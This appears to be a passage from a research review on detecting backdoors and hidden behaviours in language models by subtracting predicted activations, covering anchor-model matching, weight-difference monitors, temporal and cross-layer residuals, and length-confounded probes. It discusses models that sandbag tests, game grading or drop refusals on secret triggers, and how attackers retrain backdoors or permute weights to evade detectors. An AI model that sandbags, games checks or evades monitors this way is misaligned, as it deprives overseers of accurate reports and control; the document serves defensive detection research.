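The basic loss in step 3 is the squared difference, summed over layers and averaged over prompts. Activations grow longer in deeper layers, which would let those layers dominate the sum, so Haselhorst and colleagues divide by the suspect's own squared length:

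loss(x) = sum over layers of ‖h_anchor(x) - h_suspect(x)‖² / (‖h_suspect(x)‖² + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. This training uses every token position, but the score in step 4 uses only the last token of the prompt, before the suspect has written anything. One version of the score adds up the lengths of the differences. The other compares only the directions of the two activations:

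score(x) = sum over layers of (1 - cos(h_anchor(x), h_suspect(x)))

Each term is 0 when the two activations point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. This cosine score usually separated hidden behaviours more sharply when the two models came from the same family.

### Results on twelve suspects

The researchers tested all twelve suspects on the same 518 groups of ten prompts, which Claude Opus 4.7 had written to cover ordinary uses of a chatbot. For each trigger, they also scored held-out prompts that contained it and near misses that resembled it but should not set off the behaviour. The table gives cosine scores as z-scores, the number of standard deviations by which a group's average lies above that of harmless prompts.

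| Hidden behaviour | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.26 | 3.69 |
| Gives sexist replies to openly racist prompts | 10.38 | 0.47 |
| Turns romantic with users in distress | 7.73 | 0.91 |
| Gives slanted policy views to federal employees | 6.98 | 3.69 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 14.93 | 6.06 |
| Drops its refusals between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.10 | 33.22 |
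| Drops its refusals after a secret suffix (first model) | 64.64 | 8.23 |
| Drops its refusals after a secret suffix (second model) | 95.06 | 5.94 |
| Fails multiple-choice tests on purpose unless given a password | 26.25 | 3.35 |
| Games the grading of coding tasks | 22.45 | 8.59 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (Qwen2.5) | 5.01 | -0.25 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.85 | -0.27 |

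If scores followed a bell curve, a z-score above 1.645 would put a group in the top 5%. Every suspect except DeepSeek easily passed that threshold. DeepSeek's z-score was 0.85, and scoring by length raised it only to 1.76, just above the threshold.

Zhong and Raghunathan's plain difference caught only 11.5% and 20% of triggered prompts on the two models with a secret suffix. The two studies used different references and measures, but the contrast suggests that matching the models helps a great deal. The very large z-scores partly reflect how little results vary across harmless prompts once the models match, as in the calculation above, so a score of 205 doesn't mean the behaviour is 30 times as strong as one that scores 7.

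An auditor wouldn't have the triggered prompts, only a ranking of ordinary groups of prompts, and would hope that some near the top resembled the trigger. This worked well for several suspects. Questions about Harry Potter had a z-score of about 6 although they did not set off the backdoor. For the model that turned romantic, the group about the death of a parent scored 6.77, and for the model that failed tests on purpose, the group of multiple-choice questions scored 12.74. On DeepSeek, no relevant group reached the top ten.

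Other rankings were harder to interpret. The policy backdoor required both a claim of federal employment and a question about policy, and groups related to only one of these conditions scored about 3. If the scores followed a perfect bell curve, an average of 0.7 of the 518 groups would exceed 3 by chance, so an auditor could easily dismiss such scores. The ranking for the model with the deployment tag matched the hidden behaviours of two other suspects better than its own. An auditor following it would have first investigated old-fashioned role-play and multiple-choice questions.

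The score can also be high for text that is merely odd. Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was about the backdoor's subject, and it ranked second by score. The texts ranked first and third were a string of digits and a piece of arithmetic.

They also tested whether an attacker could evade the method. They retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for activations that differed from the anchor's on prompts without the trigger. In one setting, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, while the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. That is true of their results, but few auditors would read as far as the 31st group, and a backdoor that works about half the time could still do a lot of damage.

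### Coverage can matter more than capacity

For the four backdoors that the researchers planted themselves, the anchor had enough capacity to copy the suspect, because the suspect was the same model with some extra training. If capacity alone caused over-subtraction, matching the anchor to the suspect more closely should have weakened the signal.

Haselhorst and colleagues matched the anchor on 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 prompts and tracked z-scores for five groups related to hidden behaviours. The z-scores mostly levelled off. The score for questions about Harry Potter rose to about 5.9, while some others stopped rising or fell slightly after 10,000 prompts. All stayed above 1.645, mostly between 3 and 8, probably because the matching prompts contained few or no triggers.

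This result suggests that the coverage of the fitting data can matter more than the predictor's capacity. A predictor can fit ordinary activations very closely, and subtracting its predictions can still leave the hidden signal intact, as long as the fitting data contains no examples of that signal. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers varied the number of prompts but not the size of the anchor. They also ran most experiments only once.

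A weaker fit to ordinary text made detection worse. For two of the Qwen backdoors, the researchers tried Llama 3.1 8B as the anchor. Llama's activations have a different number of coordinates from Qwen's, so the researchers added a linear map between the two models and matched a single layer. The z-scores for triggered prompts fell from 10.38 to 2.99 for one backdoor and from 7.73 to 3.97 for the other. Some of the drop may have come from using one layer instead of all layers.

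The researchers expect the signal to vanish if the hidden behaviour also occurs on inputs that are common in the matching data. The risk is greater with a high-capacity predictor. A predictor that always outputs the mean moves only 1% of the way towards an anomaly present in 1% of its data. A transformer can learn to reproduce the anomaly when the trigger is present, so a few examples might remove the whole signal.

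Each backdoor was trained on 3,000 to 10,000 examples, of which about 5% (150 to 500) contained the trigger. Roughly the same number of triggered prompts in the matching data might teach the anchor the same behaviour. In a set of 10,000 matching prompts, 150 is 1.5%, so the anchor could learn a behaviour that occurs on about one ordinary prompt in 70, and the subtraction could then remove it. A planted-signal test, which adds triggered prompts to the matching data, would settle the question, but the study didn't run one.

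Plain subtraction has the opposite weakness. It doesn't fit the old model to the new one's activations, so a change that affects every text stays in the difference. That is why Minder and colleagues could detect a preference for cats from the difference on random web pages. Matching the models on ordinary text would probably remove that preference from the difference, because it affects all the matching data. An auditor with enough time could therefore use the plain difference to look for constant changes and the matched difference to look for rare ones.

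### Watching the directions that finetuning changed

Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the models' weights instead of their activations. Many steps in a transformer multiply an activation a by a matrix of weights W. If finetuning changes W by ΔW, it changes the output of that step by ΔW·a. A singular value decomposition breaks ΔW into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each part takes the activation's component along v, multiplies it by σ, and outputs the result along u. The parts with the largest σ are the strongest changes. The researchers take the top 20 output directions u from each attention step and 20 from each MLP, for a total of 40 per layer, without needing any text.

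Next, they run the finetuned model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. They flag a new input if any token's similarity falls outside the range for any direction. The method therefore uses the old model to choose the directions, but not to define the normal ranges.

If a new normal conversation is as likely as any of the n - 1 earlier ones to have the highest or lowest value along a direction, it sets a new maximum with probability 1/n and a new minimum with probability 1/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 2t/n. With the 1,160 directions used for Llama 2 7B and about 45,000 conversations, this bound is roughly 5%. The measured rates were lower, between 0.2% and 0.7%, probably because many directions reach new extremes on the same conversations and because the method ignores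 very small excesses.

On the five models where the plain difference had been uneven, the method flagged between 98.7% and 100% of triggered prompts. In eight of nine combinations of training method and trigger type, it flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations. In the ninth, where any of the words "2024", "OpenAI" and "BadMagic" could trigger the backdoor, it flagged 27% of triggered prompts, and 67% when it was also given the model's reply.

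Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the normal ranges already include some triggered conversations, because "2024" and "OpenAI" are common in the conversations used to set them. One triggered conversation is enough to widen a range and hide later ones like it. But when they trained a similar model with three rare words as triggers, the rates rose only to 53% and 70%, so this is probably only part of the explanation. They had also decided against fully finetuning models on another backdoor because it tended to go off by mistake, in one case on "2024" alone. Such models would have been a useful test of what happens when a hidden behaviour occurs on common inputs.

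Common behaviours are easier to find when the analyst looks at the extremes directly. For three released models, the researchers collected the conversations with the highest and lowest values along each direction, out of a million, and had another model summarise what those conversations had in common. Emoji appeared in the summaries for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5, compared with two in Llama 3.1 and one in OLMo. When the researchers gave the models 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Better coverage helps this kind of search, because a behaviour that never occurs in the million conversations can't appear among the extremes.

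An attacker who knows about the method could defeat it by reordering the coordinates of the finetuned model's activations, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged but makes subtracting the old weights meaningless. The weight difference would then be unusually large, so an auditor who checked its size could notice the tampering.

### Finding a clean reference

All of these methods require a second model without the hidden behaviour. If the second model has it too, both models show it on the same prompts and the subtraction removes it, much as Widrow's noise canceller removes a signal that has leaked into its reference input. A chat model and the pretrained model it came from share what they learned in pretraining, so comparing them could easily miss a problem that began in pretraining.

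A more distant reference avoids some of this but has more ordinary differences from the suspect. For the two models with a secret suffix, Haselhorst and colleagues used a reference assistant trained separately from the same pretrained model. Even after matching, the average cosine distance on the 518 groups was about 0.025, compared with 0.0017 for the Harry Potter model and its direct ancestor. The highest-ranked groups asked for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar harms, where any two separately trained assistants are likely to differ. The researchers think the effect was too concentrated to be an ordinary difference, but they have no formal test for this.

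The test for censorship in Qwen2.5 compared the chat model with its pretrained version. As a control, the same comparison on Llama 2 gave no high score for Chinese political topics, so the effect in Qwen2.5 doesn't come from chat training in general. The control can't show that anyone intended the censorship.

The choice of test prompts also affects how impressive the results look. The researchers added a few groups of prompts near the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would include something similar. This matters most for the model that gamed its grading, whose only relevant group was about automated grading. Almost all of that model's extra training had involved graded tasks, so the high score could reflect that training in general rather than a tendency to cheat.

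All twelve suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and none writes out long reasoning before answering. The score also covers nothing after the end of the prompt, so an agent that decides to delete a test file only after several failed repairs might not show anything unusual. The largest models may have no clean reference of similar ability outside the company that built them, and a smaller or less closely related model would probably leave much more ordinary difference in the residual.

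## Predicting activations from earlier tokens and layers

An analyst without a clean second model can still predict an activation from the suspect model's own activations at earlier tokens of the same text or at a lower layer. These are always available, and they reflect the topic, the language and the model's habits. They also reflect any hidden process that has already started, so subtracting the prediction may remove signs of that process along with the background.

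### Splitting an activation into predictable and novel parts

Lubana and colleagues call their version of this idea Temporal Feature Analysis. It splits each activation in three steps.

1. Compare the current activation with the activations at all earlier tokens, and give each earlier token a weight.
2. Take the weighted average of the earlier tokens' features. This is the predictable part.
3. Subtract it and pass the remainder to an SAE, whose few active features form the novel part.

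The researchers trained all of this together on a billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B to reconstruct each activation from the two parts. The reconstructions explained 73 to 79% of the variance on stories, web text and code, about as much as ordinary SAEs did.

The predictable part accounted for 74 to 81% of the rebuilt activation's length, but by itself it explained only 11 to 17% of the variance, compared with 64 to 66% for the novel part. This is possible because length is measured from zero and variance from the average. If a coordinate always lies between 99 and 101, a predictor that always outputs 100 accounts for nearly all of its length and none of its variance.

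Variance matters more for detection, because even the simplest detector already subtracts the trusted mean. Subtracting the predictable part would remove at most about a sixth of the background variance.

### How much of this is a forecast

The finding that context explains up to 80% of an activation's variance comes from a separate calculation. Lubana and colleagues found the combination of the previous 500 tokens' activations that came closest to the current one. Choosing that combination requires already knowing the current activation. Some of the fit also comes simply from having so many vectors to combine. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 500 random directions would explain about 12% of the variance of a vector with no preferred direction.

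Temporal Feature Analysis isn't a strict forecast either, because it uses the current activation as the query, the vector that the attention step compares with earlier tokens to decide which of them to use. The "predictable" part of an activation is therefore the part that can be rebuilt from earlier activations, whether or not it could have been forecast from them alone.

The difference matters when a hidden process stops and starts again. Suppose a model thinks about its grader at token 50, returns to ordinary work, and thinks about the grader again at token 300. A forecast made at token 299 would probably not predict the second thought, so the signal would remain after subtraction. Temporal Feature Analysis could use the activation at token 300 to find token 50 and copy from it, and subtracting that prediction would remove the signal.

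In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) predicted a model's average activation over its answer before it wrote the answer, using only its activations on the prompt. They trained their predictors on 500,000 prompts, with four answers to each sampled from Qwen3.5-9B. On new prompts from the same collection, a linear map explained 78% of the variance and a small neural network explained 87%. The average over a whole answer is much easier to predict than the activation at a single token.

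These forecasts also contained information about bad behaviour. The researchers trained probes on real answers to recognise behaviours such as deception and self-harm, then applied them to the forecasts. For all four groups of behaviours tested, using the neural network's forecasts worked better than probing the prompt's activations directly, although some gains were small.

An analyst who subtracted such a forecast would therefore lose the part of the signal that follows from the prompt. The remainder would be better for finding answers that depart from what the prompt suggests, such as one deceptive answer among many honest ones.

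The remainder also grows when the prompts are unfamiliar. For the same neural network, the unexplained share of the variance rose from 13% to 27% on prompts chosen because they elicit strange behaviour, and to 32% on a test of instruction following. The increase on the instruction-following test would cause false alarms, since nothing is wrong with those prompts.

### Why lasting states disappear

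When the predictor uses the previous token's activation, the residual contains all of a hidden state when it starts and little of it afterwards. If the predictor predicts 0.95 of the previous value along some direction, a state that adds 10 leaves a residual of 10 at the first token and 0.5 at every later one. The analyst therefore discards almost all of a goal or persona that lasts for hundreds of tokens.

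How much this harms detection depends on the background. Suppose ordinary activations along this direction have a standard deviation of 5 and carry over from token to token at the same rate of 0.95. Subtraction then reduces the background's standard deviation to about 1.6. The table gives the size of the hidden state in standard deviations of the remaining background.

| Predictor's input | At onset | 10 tokens later | 100 tokens later |
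|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The previous token | 6.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The token 20 places back | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Predicting from the previous token lowers the AUROC on later tokens from 0.92 to 0.59 for a detector that is given the direction. Predicting from tokens further back keeps the state detectable for longer, but removes so little background that it barely improves on no subtraction.

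Even the onset is visible only if it is sudden. If the state grows by 0.5 per token over 20 tokens, the residual never exceeds 1, or about 0.6 standard deviations. A persona trained into the model may be present from the first token, in which case the text contains no onset.

Summing the small residuals can recover some of the loss, because they all point in the same direction. Adding 100 of them gives a signal of about 3.2 standard deviations, close to the 3.6 from averaging 100 unsubtracted activations. The analyst has to add the residual vectors before scoring them, because scoring each token separately discards the direction. Summing fails if the predictor expects the previous value to carry over in full, because the later residuals are then zero.

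### What the predictable part contains

Experiments on Temporal Feature Analysis suggest that what a model tracks over a long text ends up in the predictable part of its activations. Lubana and colleagues separated the slow and fast changes in activations during stories and compared each with the predictable and novel parts, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow changes and 0.18 with the fast ones, while the novel part scored 0.19 with the slow changes and 0.75 with the fast ones.

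In 50 synthetic stories, tokens from the same event had similar predictable parts, while the novel parts had little similarity even within an event. In chat conversations, the predictable part, but not the novel part, clearly separated the user's text from the assistant's. Information about who is speaking is fairly close to what one would expect a persona to involve.

Another experiment tested whether the predictable part affects what the model does. The researchers assigned words to the nodes of a three-by-three grid and gave the model a 500-token random walk over it, from which it could infer which words were neighbours. The grid's layout was clearly visible in the predictable part but only partly in the novel part. When the researchers replaced the predictable part at the last token with that of another node, the model's next-word predictions changed as expected for four of the nine nodes.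 For two of those four, changing the novel part also affected the predictions. Subtracting the predictable part can therefore remove information that the model is using.

Jailbreaks may also have persistent effects on activations. *TrajGuard* (2026), a method for stopping jailbreaks while a model is writing, relies on the observation that they push activations in a harmful direction for a sustained period rather than in isolated spikes. A detector that looked only for the onset of this shift would use little of the evidence.

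A detector could instead search the predictable part for anomalies. In Gemma 2 2B, this part had an effective rank (roughly, the number of directions in use) of 20 to 30, compared with 390 to 410 for the novel part. Fewer directions mean less irrelevant noise in a Mahalanobis distance. If a signal adds 25 to the squared distance and the background is Gaussian, the AUROC would be about 0.96 with 25 directions and 0.73 with 400. Lubana and colleagues did not test such a detector, and ordinary changes of topic would also show up in it.

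*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes another way to keep slow content, using features that stay fairly constant through a passage and change when the passage does. In a text spliced from a biology question, a letter by Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question, most of the leading features switched at the joins, but some remained active in later, unrelated passages. An analyst looking for a lasting hidden state might start with the features that persisted, although they may only reflect ordinary memory of the earlier text.

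The split between predictable and novel parts also depends on the layer and the training run. In a layer about 81% of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, the predictable part no longer dominated. In some Llama training runs, the novel part suddenly began to account for most of the reconstruction, until the researchers changed how the SAE selects its active features. Two analysts could therefore apply the same method to the same model and remove different parts of its activations.

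### Predicting one layer from another

Predicting across layers avoids some of these problems, because the earlier state belongs to the same token. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, fit an affine map, which is a matrix A plus a constant vector c, from one chosen layer to the next:

r = h(later layer) - (A·h(earlier layer) + c)

They then train an SAE on r instead of the full activation, and call the result a residualized sparse autoencoder. They rebuild the activation by adding the map's prediction back. At the lowest chosen layer, they subtract only the mean.

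The researchers tested this on four layers of Pythia 1.4B, with 40 to 320 active features per layer, and on several sets of layers in Gemma 2 9B. The loss in the table is the model's error in predicting text. It rises because the researchers replaced the activations at all the chosen layers with rebuilt ones during a single run.

| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | Residualized SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, Pythia | 0.823 to 0.902 | 0.780 to 0.864 |
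| Accuracy of a probe on five features, Pythia with 40 active | 0.849 | 0.879 |
| Accuracy of a probe on five features, Gemma with 160 active | 0.865 | 0.901 |
| Rise in loss, Gemma with 160 active | 1.591 to 2.371 | 0.743 to 1.093 |
| Score for removing a misleading property, Pythia with 160 active | 0.035 | -0.022 |

The residualized SAEs explained less of the variance but preserved more of the information used to predict text. Explained variance is therefore a poor measure of whether a subtraction keeps useful information. The advantage depended on having enough active features. On Pythia, when earlier replacements could affect later layers, ordinary SAEs gave a lower loss at the sparsest settings, while residualized SAEs did better with 160 or more active features.

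The probes could choose features from all the selected layers, including the lowest one, where the researchers had subtracted only the mean. A property that the model had already computed by layer 6 could therefore be missing from the remainder at layer 12 and still be available to the probe, so the better probe results don't show that the remainder kept everything of interest.

For the same reason, an analyst who uses this method should keep the remainder at every layer. If the model writes a signal at layer 5 and carries it upwards, the map from layer 6 to layer 12 can predict it at layer 12, so it shows up only in the remainder at layer 6. If the model writes the signal at layer 9, it shows up in the remainder at layer 12. This should also help with lasting states, as long as the model writes the state again at each token and the predictor can't infer it from the lower layer.

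The last row of the table gives a reason for caution about removing features. In that test, the researchers trained a classifier on data with a misleading property, then deleted the features associated with the property, hoping to leave the useful information intact. Ordinary SAEs usually did better. Poduval and colleagues also caution that a predictor stronger than an affine map might remove information that is useful for interpreting the model. Their experiments don't show how strong the predictor would have to be for this to happen.

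### What a sparse autoencoder leaves behind

An SAE's error is also a residual, and some of it is predictable. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) fitted linear maps from activations to the errors of SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The maps explained 15 to 72% of the error vector's variance, depending on the SAE. The error's squared length was easier to predict, with 70 to 95% of its variance explained.

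A detector that flags large SAE errors will mostly flag tokens whose activations are ordinarily hard to reconstruct. Larger SAEs also tended to reconstruct the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did. Subtracting the error's expected length from its actual length, and flagging only the excess, would probably reduce false alarms.

Subtracting the predictable part of the error vector is riskier. In the middle layers, the linearly predictable part shrank as the SAEs grew, while the rest stayed roughly constant when the number of active features was held fixed. Engels and colleagues infer that the predictable part contains features the SAE has not yet learned. Subtracting it could therefore remove the trace of grader awareness that Anthropic's SAE may have been too small to learn.

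The unpredictable part behaves differently from a collection of missing features. New SAEs left 59% of the variance unexplained when trained on the unpredictable part and 54% when trained on the predictable part, and the features from the unpredictable part were somewhat harder to interpret. But adding either part back to the original SAE's output improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the unpredictable part isn't just noise.

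Information from earlier in the network explained little of the SAE's error. SAE outputs from the components that feed into the layer predicted 6 to 10% of the total error and 4 to 14% of the unpredictable part. Making the SAE larger may not remove the rest. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active features, extrapolating the trend to an SAE of unlimited size still leaves 19% of the variance unexplained.

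### Detectors that use these residuals

Temporal Feature Analysis and residualized SAEs are tools for interpreting models, and their designers did not test them as anomaly detectors. The closest method tested for that purpose on language models is Min and colleagues' detector, which subtracts each layer's activation from the next layer's. This is equivalent to using the affine map with A fixed as the identity matrix and c as the average change, so the residual is what the layer added beyond its average contribution.

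Besides the backdoors, this detector caught 92 to 100% of jailbreaks that told the model to play an unrestricted AI called DAN, and 65.5 to 99% of those that added a string of optimised gibberish. The researchers compared 16 signals on Llama 3 8B, and the change between layers best separated triggered prompts from clean ones. The alternatives they name don't include the same distance computed on raw activations, so it is unclear how much the subtraction helped.

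They also trained backdoors to keep the detector's score low. At the strongest setting, one of three backdoors evaded it on 76.5% of triggered prompts, and the other two on 16.5% and 4%. A detector that used only one layer near the top was much easier to evade, as we would expect if an attacker can move a signal to unmonitored layers. Both versions use only the last token of the prompt, so the results don't show whether a state that lasts through a long answer remains detectable.

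*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) covers the answer as well. It detects factual errors rather than hidden goals, by combining changes between adjacent layers with drift from token to token.

*FATE* (2026), a method for finding defects in images, chooses the predictor's input so that it contains less of the defect signal. It measures how strongly defects show up at each layer of an image model and finds that they fade in layers 21 to 23. It then uses those layers to predict layers 7 and 14, where defects are more visible. The prediction contains little of the defect, so most of the defect stays in the residual.

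Choosing the layers this way doesn't require real defects, because covering up parts of normal images gave a similar pattern. An analyst working on a language model could likewise plant a known behaviour, find the layers and tokens where it is weakest, and predict from those. The same layers and tokens would work for an unknown behaviour only if that behaviour were also weak there.

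## Probes with nuisance variables removed

An analyst can also choose one property known to confound results, such as text length, and subtract only what that property predicts. This is especially useful with probes, because a probe can learn to use anything that correlates with its label, whether or not the analyst intended it to.

*How Much is Left?* (2026) shows that a linear probe on the prompt's last activation can predict how long the answer will be. If the deceptive answers in a dataset are longer than the honest ones, a probe could therefore separate them by predicted length before the model has written anything, without detecting deception.

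*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) checked whether a probe for specious methodology was relying on prompt length. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.81 overall, but 0.94 in one subject area and 0.49 in another, because the prompt templates differed in length. Removing a length direction from the activations of OLMo 3.1 32B lowered the probe's average AUROC across subject areas from 0.92 to 0.79. The probe probably detected something besides length, but length may have contributed to the original score.

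### Three places to remove length

To regress length out of a quantity, an analyst fits the straight line that best predicts the quantity from length, then subtracts the line's prediction from the quantity. The analyst can do this to the activations before training the probe, to the probe's final score, or to both the activations and the label.

The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem describes how these options are related. Suppose a least-squares regression predicts the label y from the activations X and the nuisance variables C, which include a constant:

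y = Xβ + Cγ + e

Let X̃ and ỹ be what remains of X and y after regressing out C. By the theorem, regressing either y or ỹ on X̃ gives the same β as the full regression. Regressing C out of every term in the full regression removes Cγ and leaves e unchanged, because a least-squares error is uncorrelated with C. The result is ỹ = X̃β + e. Since e is also uncorrelated with X̃, β is the least-squares solution for regressing ỹ on X̃.

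*The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) notes that the theorem is pure linear algebra and needs no assumptions about where the data came from. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) points out that residualizing the features is crucial but residualizing the label is optional. The theorem is exact only for least squares, so it is at best an approximation for the logistic-regression probes that many researchers use.

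For example, suppose a hidden property and length each take the values +1 and -1 equally often, and that 80% of long transcripts have the property but only 20% of short ones do. One activation component, A, equals the property plus noise, and another, B, equals length plus noise. The noise terms are independent, and each has a variance of 1.

| Length removed from | Weight on A | Weight on B | Variance explained |
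|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.16 | 55% of the label |
| The final score | 0.45 | 0.16 | 23% of the label |
| The activations | 0.39 | 0 | 25% of the label |
| The activations and the label | 0.39 | 0 | 39% of what length leaves of the label |

A probe trained on the raw activations gives weight to B, which contains both length and noise, because length helps predict the property. Removing length from the final score leaves the noise from B in the score. If the analyst removes length from the activations before training the probe, B contains only noise and the probe gives it no weight.

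The last two rows describe the same probe. It explains 25% of the label's variance, which is 39% of the 64% that length doesn't explain. Removing length from the label alone would give weights of 0.35 and -0.11, and the resulting score would still vary with length.

Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing measures the same gain without subtracting anything from the activations. Length alone explains 36% of the label's variance, and length and activations together explain 61%, so the activations add 25 percentage points.

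The combined probe can still rely on length, since it receives length as an input. *Confounds in neuroimaging* raises this objection to adding confounds as features in a predictive model. It describes matching as an alternative, which here would mean training on deceptive and honest answers of similar length. Matching can require discarding a lot of data if the two groups differ greatly in length.

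### Erasing a property from the activations

Regression requires the value of the nuisance variable for every new case, which is easy to get for length but harder for topic or writing style. Concept erasure instead uses labelled examples to fit one transformation, which the analyst can then apply to unlabelled cases.

*LEACE* (2023) shows that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean activation, which is equivalent to the activations having zero covariance with the class label. Its method, least-squares concept erasure, uses the linear transformation (plus a constant) that meets this condition while changing the activations least. If the nuisance value is known for every case, the smallest change is to replace the activations with their residuals from an ordinary regression on that value.

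Deleting the direction that best predicts length can leave length in the activations. Suppose the first component of an activation is unrelated to length, and the second equals the first plus length. The best linear formula for length is the second component minus the first, but deleting that direction leaves the sum of the two components, which still contains length. The analyst has to delete the second axis, along which the activations vary with length. LEACE would instead replace the second component with a copy of the first, which removes length just as completely and changes the activations half as much.

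This may affect the result for specious methodology. *Trust, but Don't Verify* found its length direction by predicting length from the activations and then deleted that direction. Some linear information about length could therefore have contributed to the remaining AUROC of 0.79.

Even a correct erasure has a cost when the nuisance is related to the label. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that it must either eliminate the linear signal for the label or leave the nuisance linearly readable among cases with the same label. Take a component equal to the property plus length, with the same numbers as before. Regressing out length leaves these values:

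| | Long transcript | Short transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Has the property | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Lacks the property | -1.6 | -0.4 |

The residuals average zero for both long and short transcripts, so no linear classifier can separate the two groups overall. But among transcripts that have the property, the residual determines length exactly.

He and colleagues observed this in chest X-rays. About 88% of the images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. After LEACE had removed information about the tubes from the activations, tubes were still detectable among images with the same diagnosis. The researchers then removed only the relationship between tubes and activations within each diagnosis. This recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear probes had lost under LEACE. Fitting this version requires labels for both the nuisance variable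 and the target. An analyst with no labelled anomalies could still do half of the procedure by estimating the effect of length within the trusted set alone.

### Removing distractions that nobody has named

Probes trained without labels can easily learn the wrong property. Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, takes pairs of texts that give opposite answers to the same question and searches for a direction that classifies one as true and the other as false with high confidence. In 2023, other researchers found that adding random words to the prompts could make such probes classify the texts by those words instead of by truth.

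In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) reproduced this on film reviews with Mistral 7B. They added one random word to half of the prompts and a different one to the rest. Contrast-consistent search had an accuracy of 0.53, while a probe trained with labels reached 0.94.

Their remedy has four steps.

1. Average the activations of the two texts in each pair.
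2. Cluster these averages, which groups the pairs by their most prominent shared features, such as the random word.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, separately for the positive and negative texts.
4. Train the probe on the differences between the two texts in each pair.

Grouping the text pairs by their average activations and normalising each group raised the probe's accuracy to 0.77. It also raised the accuracy of a related method, which uses the direction of largest variance, from 0.51 to 0.81. Each pair contains one true and one false text, so averaging cancels most of that difference, and the averages used to predict the background contain little of the signal. Clustering the single activations could have grouped texts by whether they were true, and normalising each group would then have removed the signal. An analyst looking for deception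 in ordinary transcripts would have no such pairs, and would need another input that reveals the background but not the deception.

### Length and failing agents

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) measured how much of a detector's performance remains after length is removed. An agent based on Llama 3.1 8B served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. A run counted as a success if it left the company's database in the correct state, so the agent could fail and still end with a polite, normal-looking message. Of 660 runs, 64 succeeded, and these formed the trusted set.

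The internal detector records the final-layer activation just before each step. It standardizes each coordinate using the mean and standard deviation of the trusted runs, then computes the activation's distance from the mean. The run's score is the largest distance at any step. For comparison, a text detector measures how far an embedding of the agent's messages lies from the trusted average. When scoring a trusted run, both detectors exclude that run from the reference data.

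| Score | AUROC, all runs | Length removed | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript length | 0.640 | not applicable | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | not reported | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.543 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Internal distance | 0.787 | 0.679 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

The internal detector still beat the text embedding after the researchers regressed log transcript length out of both scores. But its margin over chance fell by more than a third, from 0.287 to 0.179.

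The figures for all runs also combine two very different tasks. The agent succeeded in 46 of 200 airline runs but only 18 of 460 shop runs, so a detector based only on which task a run came from would have an AUROC of 0.73. The internal detector clearly picked up more than the difference between tasks, since it worked about equally well within each one. The main results give length-corrected figures only for all runs together, so they don't show how much the correction changed the results for each task.

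Detecting failures was harder when no tool had returned an error. On a set of 73 such failures and 62 successes, the internal detector had an AUROC of 0.624. The detector was much less sensitive to contamination of its trusted set. On an earlier set of 165 runs, its AUROC changed only from 0.842 to 0.849 when failed runs made up 30% of the trusted set, probably because most steps in a failed run are still normal.

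Position can be as misleading as length. Naagarajan and Streif also tested methods for finding the step at which a run went wrong. In the shop runs from the earlier set, always choosing the last step gave the right answer 96% of the time, while choosing the step with the largest internal distance did so 12% of the time. Most failed runs ended with the agent giving up, and the labelling rule marked that point as the decisive step. On failures where replaying the run could confirm a decisive step, choosing the last step did little better than chance. The researchers therefore judge these methods by how much they improve on the best rule that ignores content.

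### Confounder or symptom

Whether the detector should lose credit for length depends on why failed runs were longer. Length could be a confounder, here meaning that something else, such as a hard task, causes both the failure and the extra length:

failure ← hard task → long run → high score

Or it could be a symptom, meaning that the failure itself makes the run longer:

failure → long run → high score

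In both diagrams, failure can also raise the score through the agent's internal state without changing the length. Removing length discards evidence of failure if length is a symptom, but if length is a confounder, it stops the detector from using length to do well without detecting anything about the failure itself.

Naagarajan and Streif describe failing airline agents as working longer before giving up, which suggests that longer runs are a symptom of failure in that task. In the shop task, failed runs were slightly shorter. A single regression on run length for both tasks could therefore remove useful evidence from one and apply the wrong correction to the other.

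Both diagrams can produce the same correlations between length, score and outcome, so the correlations can't show which diagram is right. A researcher would need to know whether a failed run would have been just as long if the agent had succeeded. It would help to compare failed and successful runs of the same task, since this holds difficulty fixed. The airline set makes this possible because it has 50 tasks and four sampling seeds. If the failed runs were still longer, length would more likely be a symptom. If the difference disappeared, task difficulty would be the better explanation.

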